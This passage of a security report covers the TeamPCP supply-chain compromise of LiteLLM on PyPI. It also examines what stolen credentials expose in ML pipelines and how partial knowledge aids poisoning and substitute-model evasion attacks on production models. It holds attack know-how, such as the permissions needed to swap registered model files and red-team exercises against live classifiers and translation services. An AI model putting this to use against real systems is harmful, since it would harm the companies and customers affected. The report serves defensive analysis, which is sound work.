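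On 26 August 2026, Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them. Police called them "principal participants", according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. KrebsOnSecurity says one of them is the spokesperson, who told the site in July that he had stopped committing crimes for the group just before the LiteLLM attack and that someone else had taken over. He said he had earned about $20,000 from the group in total.

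### From a security scanner to two malicious releases

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for checking software for known weaknesses, which TeamPCP had already compromised. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign had also passed through npm, Aqua's internal code and the security company Checkmarx before reaching LiteLLM.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses in the company's build system. The system ran every step, from tests and security scans to publishing releases, in one shared environment. The credentials for publishing releases were stored there as fixed values that didn't expire. The system also didn't specify which version of the Trivy security scanner to use, so it could pick up a compromised one.

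Any one of these might have done little harm alone, but together they let an altered security scanner read publishing credentials it didn't need. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, traces the malicious releases to an API token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM had first suspected that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but with the token they didn't have to log in as the maintainer.

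The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on 24 March 2026. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The attackers left LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub unchanged, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Three days later, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, were also available on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

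### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right, because PyPI received its first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes had already passed.

The number of downloads also fits the longer period of 152 minutes better than 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. That would be almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, but people normally install all versions of LiteLLM combined about 1,700 times a minute. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations took the newest version. The number of affected machines was probably well below 119,000, since automated build systems may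 download the same package many times a day.

Users who had pinned the version in advance were not affected, including everyone running LiteLLM's official container image, which specified the exact version of each package it needed. LiteLLM had worked with PyPI to delete the releases by 16:00 UTC, and it advised everyone else to check anything installed before then.

### What the malware collected

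The first outsiders to report the attack to PyPI worked at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM to connect its product to several model providers. One of its engineers had a plugin in the code editor Cursor that installed LiteLLM automatically. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started, and a bug made it launch copies of itself until the engineer's machine crashed. Without that bug, the attack might have stayed hidden for much longer.

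FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected environment variables, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, records of typed commands, credentials for the three largest cloud providers, and the SSH keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. The malware encrypted this data and sent it to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own.

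The malware also looked for access to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. If it found a suitable token, it read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine. Many ML teams train and run their models on such clusters. In the fraud pipeline, one infected job could therefore expose its own keys and those of the live fraud service.

LiteLLM's users were particularly valuable victims because the program is designed to hold keys for language models. A machine running it probably has several keys, often next to the cloud credentials for the application that uses them. The AI-training contractor Mercor was among the companies affected.

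### The stolen data in August

In August 2026, the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock examined the stolen data. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* (2026) reports that they found credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung, Airbus's US defence business and the London Stock Exchange Group. CloudSEK also counted 434,000 affected build and deployment pipelines.

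An FBI official gave a lower figure after the Australian arrests, saying that TeamPCP's code had "potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations worldwide", iTnews reported. That figure covers the group's attacks in general, while CloudSEK's covers LiteLLM alone. Both can be true, because "more than a thousand" is only a minimum. CloudSEK's count better indicates how many organisations lost credentials, but it doesn't show how many of them had a further intrusion.

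Nearly five months after the attack, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested keys from the stolen data and found that some still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. Both could be true if the organisation had issued new keys without revoking the old ones. A company may also miss a key if it doesn't know that a plugin installed LiteLLM on one of its machines.

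## What a valid credential reveals about a pipeline

A working credential often gives an intruder better information than a leaked document, because the pipeline's own records are up to date. The intruder seldom has to break anything to read them, because data scientists need to know which data trained a model and which programs depend on it, and ML software is designed to make this easy to see.

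### Experiment trackers

Anyone with read access to an experiment tracker can see the records of training runs, which point to other parts of the pipeline. MLflow, an open-source tracker with a model registry, links each model to its measured performance and to the datasets behind it. Weights & Biases, a commercial tracker, automatically records the address of the code repository and the ID of the latest commit. In public projects it hides the commit ID and the command that started the run from outsiders, but someone with a stolen employee login can see both.

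In the fraud pipeline, one run could lead an intruder to the code repository, the feature store and the training data. It would also show how well the model performed, and older runs would show which versions the team rejected. Trackers keep this information so that a data scientist can repeat an experiment months later or work out why a new model does worse than the last one.

Many employees can read the tracker even though no one decided to give them access. Under MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a user with no applicable role gets the server's default permission, which is read access unless an administrator changes it.

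Software flaws can give a credential more access than its permissions allow. According to the security company Rapid7, MLflow versions up to 3.9.0 let any signed-in user list every model version, with its description, tags and source address, regardless of permissions. *CVE-2025-15381 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes another flaw, which let users with no permission on an experiment read its traces, the records of how a program handled individual requests.

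### Feature stores

A feature store's catalogue is the most direct description of a model's inputs. The open-source feature store Feast keeps feature definitions in a catalogue that users and services share. Feast's *Overview* explains that these definitions connect features to their data sources and to model versions.

Feast also lets a team group the features that one model uses under a single name, such as "my_model_v1". According to Feast's *ADR-0001*, a record of this design decision, teams previously had no way to track which features a model used and made mistakes keeping the lists by hand. Feast did not initially version these groups, so teams put the version in the name. An intruder who finds a group called "fraud_score_v7" learns that the company has a fraud model, roughly how many times it has changed, and what its inputs are.

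The catalogue also shows where the inputs come from. Databricks' *Discover features and track feature lineage* describes how a commercial feature store lists the raw data sources, notebooks and jobs behind each feature table. For the fraud model, the catalogue might show that the "distance from the last shop" feature combines the company's card records with a list of shop addresses from an outside supplier. The intruder then knows about a second data source, which the company may protect less carefully. Feast can also record an owner for each group of features, typically the email address of the person who maintains it.

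Databricks and Feast both show how fresh the values are. Databricks displays the scheduled jobs that compute a table and the last time a job or notebook wrote to it. Feast records how long a value stays valid and which periods it has already loaded for live use. Engineers need this information to notice when a job has stopped running, but it also shows how long a false value would last. If a nightly job recomputes the number of purchases on each card, a false count stays in the store for a day at most, but a training job that runs during that day will copy it into its training data.

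Several models often share a feature, and the catalogue shows which ones. Databricks links each feature to the models, endpoints, jobs and notebooks that use it. Feast added similar links in version 0.62 by connecting to MLflow, as Vanshika's *Native MLflow Integration for Feast* describes. Before that, an engineer who wanted to know which models would break if a feature changed had to search the code and ask around. Now the engineer can look this up in an index from features to models. An intruder who wanted to do as much damage as possible could use the same index to find the feature used by the most models.

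The connection also copies feature names into the tracker when a training run fetches its features, so someone with a credential for the tracker alone can see part of the feature store's catalogue. Feast also records the number of rows and either the column names and dates or the database query that selected the rows. An optional setting, off by default, saves the selection itself, which in the fraud pipeline would be a list of cards and times. Even then, Feast skips tables of more than 100,000 rows unless someone raises the limit.

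None of this shows how much weight the model gives each feature or at what score the company declines a purchase. A credential that shows a feature's description may also not give access to its values. Feast's *Permission* lists "describe" and "read" as separate actions. In an older Databricks feature store, permissions covered a feature table's catalogue entry but not the underlying table, and other users had no permissions on a new entry by default, according to Microsoft's *Control access to feature tables*.

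The newer Databricks catalogue makes connections between data easier to see. According to Microsoft's documentation, users need only the right to browse a catalogue to see where a table's data comes from and where it goes, although notebooks and jobs keep their own permissions. Employees who can't open a table may therefore still learn which systems feed it. Databricks' *Explore features in Unity Catalog* states that any table with a primary key (a column that identifies each row) counts as a feature table, and that feature tables are automatically available in every workspace with access to the catalogue. A table can therefore become searchable as model input without anyone choosing to list it.

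Feast's defaults matter more than its list of permissions, because Feast checks no permissions until an administrator turns authorisation on. Even then, any user can do anything to a resource that no rule covers. Administrators can find these resources quickly because Feast can list them.

### Model registries and container registries

The security company JFrog, in *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), calls the model registry the "single source of truth" for an organisation's models. An intruder who has found 400 training runs in the tracker may not know which ones matter. The registry shows which version is in production, and often how well it performed and which features it uses. Engineers need this information to deploy the right version and to roll back to an older one if it fails.

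Model files are usually stored outside the model registry. The conference talk *Becoming the Trainer* (Hawkins, 2025) shows that in MLflow, Amazon's SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, a registry entry points to the training run that produced the model. The run's output files are in a separate storage system with its own permissions. A credential that opens only the registry may therefore reveal where a model is stored without giving access to it.

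An intruder with access to a container registry can see the exact versions of the software that runs alongside the model, because the production machines have to install what the team tested. The intruder can then compare those versions with public lists of known flaws. Container images may also contain addresses of other systems, or a key that a developer left in them.

Some container images also contain the model. JFrog found that Seldon Core, an open-source program for running models in production, packages models this way. Anyone who can download such an image can get a full copy of the model, even without access to the model registry. Restricting the model registry may therefore not protect the model if all of a company's engineers can download images from the container registry.

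### Schedulers and serving endpoints

A workflow scheduler starts the pipeline's jobs in the right order. In the fraud pipeline, it would run jobs that copy in the night's records, compute the features, train a model, test it and submit it for approval. Its screens show each step, when it last ran and whether it failed, and the job definitions name the systems that each step reads and writes. Engineers need all of this in one place to repair failed jobs. The scheduler therefore shows more of the pipeline than any other component, though it may hold little data.

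Permission to create a job is far more powerful than permission to view one, because a job is a program that runs on the company's machines. JFrog examined six open-source ML platforms and found that three, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, by default let anyone who could reach them over the network, including an intruder, run code this way without a credential. The platforms' makers expected users to put them on a trusted network or add a login.

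Permission to query a serving endpoint gives only black-box access. Someone who can read the endpoint's settings can see which model version it runs and where it gets its features. The logs can reveal much more. Databricks' serving product automatically captures requests and responses so engineers can monitor and debug models. For the fraud model, that log would contain real purchases with their scores, so an intruder could study how the model treats thousands of cases without sending it any requests.

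### IBM's tests with stolen credentials

In 2025, IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to test their security by attacking them, published two studies of what an attacker can do on ML platforms after getting a valid credential. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January) covers Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML, a smaller commercial platform. *Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins, June) covers Azure again, along with SageMaker and MLflow.

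Each example in the January study used a different kind of credential. On Azure, an attacker deceived a data scientist to get an access token, then used it to copy the models available to that person. On BigML, an API key left in a public code repository gave access to private training datasets. BigML's keys don't expire, so an old one may still work. On Vertex AI, a token from an ML engineer's computer gave access to every model the engineer could open.

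These attacks didn't need a flaw in the platforms because the attacker had the same access as the account's owner. Hawkins and Thompson also showed that an attacker with suitable access could poison training data.

For SageMaker, Hawkins gives the minimum permissions for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Permission on SageMaker | Permission on storage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a registered model | Read-only | Read-only |
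| Replacing a registered model's files | Read-only | Read and write |
| Running code on a notebook's machine | Full access | None needed separately |

An attacker can replace a model without permission to change anything in SageMaker itself, because the registry only points to files in storage. An administrator who checked only the SageMaker permissions would wrongly conclude that the account could do no harm. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so the replacement file could give the attacker control of the production machine and any credentials on it. Hawkins showed the same result on Azure with a data scientist's token.

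The minimums in the table are Amazon's ready-made sets of permissions, which apply to all of a customer's storage. An attacker who wants one model would probably need access only to where it is stored, so narrower permissions could be enough.

In other examples, a credential for one product gave access to another. A data scientist's Azure account opened a notebook containing a plain-text MLflow password, which gave access to the tracker and its models. A code repository token led to SageMaker because the company's automation fetched and ran the training code without checking who had changed it. Hawkins notes that training machines often hold credentials for trackers and data lakes, which are large stores of a company's raw data.

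Hawkins and colleagues had carried out the June attacks in tests for clients, so the attacks worked in real companies as well as in a laboratory. But Hawkins doesn't report how many clients the team tested or how often the attacks failed. The studies are therefore good evidence of what a credential with given permissions can do, but weak evidence of how many stolen credentials have them. Hawkins also published rules for detecting the attacks.

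Other researchers have found permissions that allowed more than their names suggested. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a flaw, now fixed, that let someone with Azure's "Reader" role run code in notebooks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that someone with permission to run custom training jobs on Vertex AI could gain access to all the data services in a project.

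Orca Security reported that someone with access to an Azure workspace's storage could run code on the workspace's machines, in some configurations with the permissions of whoever had created the machine. Microsoft replied that this was by design, because it treats access to the storage as equivalent to access to the machines. It also updated its documentation and made technical changes. A company that had treated the two kinds of access as separate would have underestimated what someone could do with any storage credential it had issued.

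### Reach as a graph

A company can work out the reach of a credential by drawing a directed graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between them. Some nodes are credentials and the others are assets, meaning systems or stores of data. An arrow runs from a credential to each asset it opens, and from an asset to each credential stored in it. The reach of a credential c is then

R(c) = all assets that someone can get to from c by following the arrows.

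To calculate it, the company lists the assets the credential opens, looks for other credentials in them, adds the assets those open, and continues until it finds nothing new. *SoK* (2025), a review of how AI agents get and use permissions, reports a similar definition from earlier research, which counts all the resources a user can access in a graph of permissions.

Suppose a notebook in the fraud pipeline contains a token that gives access to the experiment tracker, the feature store and a storage bucket, which is a folder in cloud storage. The bucket contains a deployment key that gives access to the container registry, the model registry and the serving system. The serving system, in turn, contains a key to the data lake.

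| Credential | Where the intruder finds it | What it opens | Assets reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook token | In the notebook | Tracker, feature store, bucket | 3 |
| Deployment key | In the bucket | Container registry, model registry, serving system | 6 |
| Data lake key | In the serving system | Data lake | 7 |

The notebook token opens three assets directly but has a reach of seven. If the company removed the deployment key from the bucket, the reach would fall to three. Removing the data lake key from the serving system instead would reduce it to six, and removing the notebook's access to the bucket would reduce it to two.

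The deployment key reaches only four assets, because nothing it opens gives access to the tracker, the feature store or the bucket. In this pipeline, a data scientist's notebook token therefore reaches more assets than the key that controls production.

Measurements of real credentials suggest that a credential can give wide access even before anyone uses it to find a second one. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials exposed on websites, found 119 working GitHub credentials that opened 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. That is an average of about 82 repositories per credential, though a few credentials may have opened far more than that and many far fewer. The credentials allowed changes to the code in all 9,720 repositories and gave administrator rights over 7,942. In another case in the study, exposed credentials gave full access to several Amazon cloud services, including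 one that stores other credentials.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph doesn't show that some arrows are harder to follow than others. An intruder might find a key in a bucket of 20 files within minutes but miss it in a bucket of 20 million. The arrow is also the same whether a key is in a protected vault or a text file. The number of assets doesn't show their value either. The seventh asset in the example is the data lake, which may hold every card record the company has, while the tracker may hold little of interest to a thief.

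The calculation also includes only the links that someone has entered. It leaves out forgotten keys, which are often the ones an intruder uses, and it can miss links that involve no stored credential, such as the one Orca found between storage and machines on Azure. The calculated reach is therefore a minimum if the entered links are correct, but it may be too high if the company has included a key that no longer works.

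An arrow also doesn't distinguish reading from writing. Suppose the deployment key can write to the container registry, read the model registry and restart the serving system, as in the fraud pipeline. Restarting the serving system doesn't reveal the keys inside it, but someone who can also replace the software it loads may be able to get them. The arrow to the data lake then depends on having both permissions, which a simple graph can't show.

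*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) refines the graph by replacing each service with several nodes, one for each identity that the service uses. ("Blast radius" is a common name for reach.) An identity with few permissions then no longer inherits the arrows of a powerful one. The paper also removes any arrow that the network or the company's access rules would block. The company can then look for the best places to cut the graph, taking into account how much each cut would slow the system down. Separating a powerful identity causes little slowdown if it seldom contacts the rest of the system, as might be true of a deployment key used twice a day.

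### Attack graphs for ML systems

Attack graphs are an older and more detailed way to calculate where an intruder can go. MulVAL, an open-source program that security researchers have used since 2005, builds them from facts and rules. A fact might be that a server runs a faulty program or that a firewall allows a connection. A rule lists the conditions that must all hold before the intruder gains something, such as control of the server. That gain becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

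This solves the problem with the deployment key, because a rule can require both permissions. But according to the 2023 survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity*, these graphs don't support proper reasoning about cause and effect when a rule depends on something being absent, such as a rule that an intruder succeeds only if no one is monitoring the log.

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) extended the attack-graph tool MulVAL to ML pipelines. They argued that existing tools treated a training data file like any other file, even though changing it can influence a model on a different machine. Their version covers 15 kinds of asset, including the feature store and the model repository. It separates 11 kinds of access from eight kinds of knowledge, and its rules connect the two. For example, an attacker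 who can read the model file also counts as knowing the model.

The demonstration used an invented small company network with a public website, a prediction service, and a feature store behind a firewall. A training server built a new model from the feature store every hour. The program found two ways to make the model give a wrong prediction. In the evasion path, the attacker poses as a customer and sends the prediction service many inputs until one succeeds. In the poisoning path, the attacker takes over the website through a software flaw, uses the website's connection to reach the feature store, exploits another flaw there to change the stored data, and waits for the next training run.

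They calculated the risk of each path by multiplying the likelihood of every step by the impact of the attack:

evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The last number in each line is the impact. Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion but half the risk, because the attacker has to exploit two software flaws first. Bitton and colleagues therefore advise the company to deal with the evasion path first.

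A stolen credential would reverse that advice. An intruder with a key that can write to the feature store needs neither software flaw. The method assigns a likelihood of 1 to any step that doesn't depend on a flaw, so the risk of poisoning becomes 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23, which is higher than the risk of evasion. The original ranking holds only for attackers who start outside the company with no credentials.

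The numbers are also less exact than they look. The likelihoods for the software flaws are weights from a standard scoring system, not measured frequencies of attack. For the poisoning step, the paper's general formula assigns a likelihood of 0.71 to an attack that performs poorly, but its example uses 0.35. The example makes more sense, since such an attack should succeed less often. But with 0.71, the two risks would be almost equal, with poisoning slightly ahead. Because the ranking depends on this choice, it can help decide what to examine first, but it can't establish which risk is greater.

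The reach graph needs far less information than an attack graph. A team can draw one from a list of its credentials and what they open, while MulVAL also needs details of software flaws, network connections and file permissions, and rules that someone has to write. Even for their small network, Bitton and colleagues limited the analysis to one threat and two attack techniques to keep the graph readable. The reach graph is the better starting point for a company deciding what to do about a stolen token today. An attack graph is more useful for comparing possible repairs to a system the company already understands well.

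*ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL again, adding rules for applications built on AI agents. *SecMLOps* (2026) instead examines ML pipelines with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that includes tampering and information disclosure. A team applies the checklist before training begins. This takes less preparation than a graph and may identify threats that nobody has written a rule for, but it doesn't calculate how one stolen credential leads to another.

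## How much partial knowledge helps an attack on the model

Someone who has read the fraud team's feature catalogue may know enough to build an imitation of the fraud model. Researchers call the imitation a substitute model and the real one the target. The attacker looks for inputs that the substitute misjudges and submits them to the target. The target often makes the same mistakes, an effect researchers call transfer.

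Attacks transfer because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to separate cases in similar ways. Two fraud models built independently would probably both flag a burst of purchases on one card, and both might miss the same unusual pattern. To build a good substitute model, an attacker has to know or guess what inputs the target receives, what kind of model it is, and what its training data looks like. Leaked documents and the pipeline's own records can reveal all of this.

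A substitute also lets the attacker test attacks without leaving a trace in the company's logs. A failed attempt on the fraud model itself appears there as a declined purchase.

### Transfer rate and overall success

The transfer rate is the share of inputs that mislead the target, out of those that mislead the substitute. Suppose an attacker prepares 200 inputs. The substitute misjudges 160 of them, and the target misjudges 40 of those 160. The transfer rate is

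40 / 160 = 25%.

Suppose the target also misjudges 4 of the 40 inputs that failed on the substitute. The attacker's overall success is then

(40 + 4) / 200 = 22%.

Studies differ in which of these two figures they report. The attacker knows neither before trying the inputs on the target, and knows only that 160 of 200 inputs (80%) misled the substitute. That success rate can be high simply because the substitute is a poor model and easy to mislead.

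### The FAIL framework

Older studies of transfer usually withheld one kind of knowledge from the attacker, most often the target's learning algorithm. In *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) pointed out that security companies more often keep their features secret. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker by their knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training instances (individual examples), and by their leverage, the power to change features.

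Leverage is separate from knowledge because an attacker may know about a feature but be unable to change it. A card thief can choose the amount and time of a purchase but can't change how long the cardholder has had the account. Changing one feature may also change another. A thief who splits a large purchase into five small ones lowers the amount of each purchase but raises the number of purchases in the past hour.

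Suciu and colleagues first tested an evasion attack on a small neural network that recognised about 99% of handwritten digits correctly. They ran 11 experiments of 100 attacks each, restricting the attacker in one respect at a time.

| Restriction on the attacker | Attacks that misled the attacker's own model | Attacks that misled the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Part of each image hidden | 67–86% | 3–7% |
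| Different architecture | 82–99% | 10–20% |
| Incomplete or different training data | 90–96% | 18–19% |
| Able to change only 18% or 41% of the image | 80% | 4–34% |

The last column gives overall success, which also sets an upper limit on the transfer rate. In one experiment, the attacker's substitute network had one layer fewer than the target. The substitute misjudged 99% of the inputs and the target misjudged 10%, so the transfer rate was at most 10/99, or about 10%. An attacker who relied on the substitute's results would have expected almost every attempt to work.

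Any gap in the attacker's knowledge cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 20% or less. Hiding features from the attacker reduced it the most. Limiting how much of the image the attacker could change could reduce success just as much, even when the attacker knew everything about the model, but the limit had no effect once the attacker could change 62% of the image.

Earlier researchers reported success above 80% with substitutes of a different architecture and concluded that architecture wasn't a factor. Suciu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how those researchers chose the substitute's training data, which made the substitute much more similar to the target. If they are right, an attacker can make up for not knowing the architecture by having better data.

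### The same gaps in poisoning attacks

Suciu and colleagues also designed a poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds a few correctly labelled examples to the training data so that the model misjudges one chosen case. They tried it 1,717 times on a detector of malicious Android apps that uses 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests.

With full knowledge, the attack succeeded half the time. It succeeded 12% of the time when the attacker knew 60% of the features, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. Other gaps in knowledge reduced success less. The attack succeeded 33% to 35% of the time when the attacker's learning algorithm or settings differed from the target's, and 21% to 29% when the attacker had fewer or different training examples.

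Against a classifier of everyday photographs, by contrast, the poisoning attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and between 62% and 71% with partial knowledge. Hiding the outer part of each picture made little difference, probably because the rest still showed most of the object. A fraud model's features are more like the malware detector's, because each one records a separate fact. An attacker can't use the purchase amount to work out the distance from the last shop, for example.

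Two further tests showed how leverage affects attackers with full knowledge. In the first, the target model predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Attackers succeeded 63% of the time when they could influence many of its features, but only 5% when they could influence a few. In the second, the model predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit, partly from Twitter posts. Attackers could write posts but couldn't change the official records of the flaws, and they succeeded only 6% of the time.

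### Why some substitutes work better than others

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave a mathematical account of transfer. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how strongly a model's error responds to a small change in each feature. An attacker with full knowledge changes the input in the direction of the target's gradient, where the error grows fastest. An attacker with a substitute has to use the substitute's gradient instead. For a small change of size ε, the target's error then grows by about

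ε × (size of the target's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the substitute is as good as the target. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack has no effect.

Suppose a target model has two features and an error gradient of (3, 4), which has size 5. A change of size 0.1 in the best direction raises the error by 0.5. If the attacker uses a substitute model with the gradient (4, 3), the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 24/25 = 0.96, so the error rises by 0.48, almost as much. If the attacker doesn't know that the second feature exists, the substitute's gradient has only a first component. The cosine is then 3/5 = 0.6, and the error rises by only 0.3. When the target has thousands of features and the substitute lacks many of them, the attack can lose much more of its effect.

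The size of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is to small changes in its input, and it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues found that, among models of the same type, simpler ones had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. A company can therefore train a simpler model to weaken attacks transferred from another one, though this may reduce accuracy.

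The third influence on transfer is how stable the substitute is. A complex model fits random quirks of its own training data, and an input that exploits one of them is unlikely to mislead a model trained on different data. Simpler substitutes therefore worked better on average for evasion. In poisoning attacks, the best substitutes were generally about as complex as the target, so knowledge of the target's training settings was more useful.

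In their main evasion experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten eights from nines. The target and the attacker's substitute each learned from a separate set of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. Cutting the substitute's data to 1,180 images made little difference when the substitute was simple. They concluded that an attacker with a small amount of similar data could mislead most of the models while knowing almost nothing about them. Tests on Android malware confirmed the main findings, although one type of model, the random forest, resisted attack much better there than on digits.

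Suciu and colleagues, by contrast, found that gaps in knowledge of the architecture or training data cut success to a fifth or less, but their attacker had a different task. It had to make the model choose one particular wrong digit out of nine, while Demontis and colleagues used only eights and nines, so any mistake was the one the attacker wanted. Demontis and colleagues also gave every attacker the full list of features. Their result therefore shows that an attacker can do without the architecture and the original training data for some purposes, but it doesn't show that an attacker can do without the features.

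### Attacks on commercial systems

Researchers have also used substitute models against products in use. In 2021, a team at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, as MITRE records in its ATLAS catalogue. The product computed a file's features on the customer's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud, so the team could find out what the features were without seeing the model. Most of the malicious files they altered got past the detector.

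The researchers knew the model's features, but they could also run their own files through the product, and they used its verdicts to train the substitute. MITRE's summary therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that feature knowledge was enough for the attack. An intruder with only the feature list would have to find labelled examples elsewhere.

In another of MITRE's cases, Proofpoint's email filter leaked its model's scores in the headers of the messages it processed. In 2019, researchers used the scores to build a copy of the filter and then to write malicious emails that the real one let through. An attacker can learn much more from an exact score than from a verdict of "spam" or "not spam", because the score shows whether a change to a message helped even when the filter still blocks it.

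Attacks also transfer between language systems. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services by training a model on their output. Inputs that misled the copy also misled Google Translate and Systran, causing them to change words the researchers had targeted, produce vulgar text or drop sentences. In 2019, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from its published description and public materials before OpenAI released the full version. They didn't test whether attacks on their copy also worked on the original, but their work shows that a good enough description can sometimes replace the model file.

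*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), by Vasisht Duddu and colleagues, covers both classifiers and models that generate text or images. It draws on earlier studies to list, without ranking, four things that improve transfer from a substitute model to the target: better data for the substitute, data distributed more like the target's training data, a substitute that behaves more like the target, and a more similar architecture.

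Duddu and colleagues also point out that attackers can share what they learn. An attacker who queries a model many times to find one misleading input usually discards the other answers, but another attacker could use them to train a substitute model. In the fraud pipeline, the serving endpoint's log would work equally well as training data.

### The Azure red-team exercise

In 2020, Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, set out to disrupt an internal Azure cloud service. According to MITRE, the team entered the network with a valid account and found the model file and the training data it needed. It then achieved its goal by making the live service misclassify inputs.

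At a conference in February 2021, Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft described what appears to be the same exercise. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* reports that the service assigned each request for computing resources to a physical machine. The team could make the service overload a machine, denying service to that machine's other users.

The two accounts differ on what the team had. MITRE records that the team had the model file. In Anderson's version, the team built its own model from training data that anyone could view, and the result was "likely not identical" to the one in production. If MITRE's account is right, the exercise was a white-box attack and provides little evidence about partial knowledge. If Anderson's is right, an inexact substitute was good enough to disrupt a working service. Neither account gives the number of failed attempts,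 so the exercise can't be compared with the laboratory success rates.

On either account, the team got what it needed because an ordinary login gave access to ML artifacts. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) concludes that access control and permissions are still the most important protection for ML systems, and warns against assuming that a model is safe because outsiders can't reach it.

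### Which facts are worth protecting

The model file is the most valuable thing an intruder can read. With it, the attacker doesn't need a substitute model and can check every attempt in advance. In the digit experiments, the success rate was 80% with the model file and at most 20% without it.

The complete list of features and their definitions probably comes next. Part of the list may help an attacker surprisingly little, since an attacker who knew 60% of the malware detector's features succeeded only 12% of the time. A company whose main design document has leaked can therefore still gain from protecting the features the document left out.

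An attacker mostly needs training examples of the right kind. Grosse and colleagues note that someone attacking an image classifier may need only some suitable images, not necessarily the ones the victim used. Anyone can collect photographs, so hiding an image dataset achieves little. Card purchases marked as disputed or undisputed are much harder to get. A small sample of the fraud team's data, left in a notebook, could be nearly as useful for building a substitute model as the whole collection, and the team should protect it accordingly.

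Knowing the general type of model hardly matters by comparison. Attackers can guess it or try several, and an attack developed on a simple substitute often works against a more complicated target. Knowing the model matters more when a company has taken a public model and trained it further on its own data, because an attacker who learns which public model it used can download much of the target itself. In another exercise in 2020, a Microsoft team identified the public model behind a new product, downloaded it, and used it to prepare a successful evasion attack.

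Exact thresholds and scores may matter more than the FAIL experiments suggest, because those experiments test only attackers who build models. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics. A thief who has learned the fraud team's review threshold can exploit it without building a substitute model.

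The ranking depends on a few public datasets of digits, photographs, faces and Android apps. Most of them have far more features than a typical company's model. Grosse and colleagues found that datasets in practice often have fewer features than those in security research. With fewer features, an attacker may have to change each one more noticeably, but can learn the whole feature list from a single page. *Towards Secure MLOps* adds that researchers usually study each kind of attack alone in controlled conditions and rarely follow it through a whole pipeline.

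Suciu and colleagues also restricted their attackers in only one respect at a time, and what the attackers did know was accurate. A real intruder may have half the features, no training data and a design document from two years ago. The document may describe a feature the team has since removed, or planned but never built. Attackers with such gaps and errors would probably do worse than the table suggests, unless they could query the target and correct their mistakes.

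Even a modest loss of accuracy can matter if the company reacts to failures. Suppose it blocks a card after three declined purchases, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. An attacker who succeeds 80% of the time has a 99% chance of getting at least one purchase through before the block. With a 7% success rate, the chance is about 20%.

Given these results, the fraud team should restrict the model file, the labelled purchases and the full feature definitions before it worries about a slide that names the type of model. It can also include features in the model that a thief can't alter, such as the age of the account, because these still constrain the thief after the feature list has leaked. If the team has to retrain the model after a leak, it can also replace a few features. The thief then couldn't tell which entries in the leaked list were wrong without testing them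 on the live service.

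## The Claude Mythos Preview and Fireworks AI intrusions

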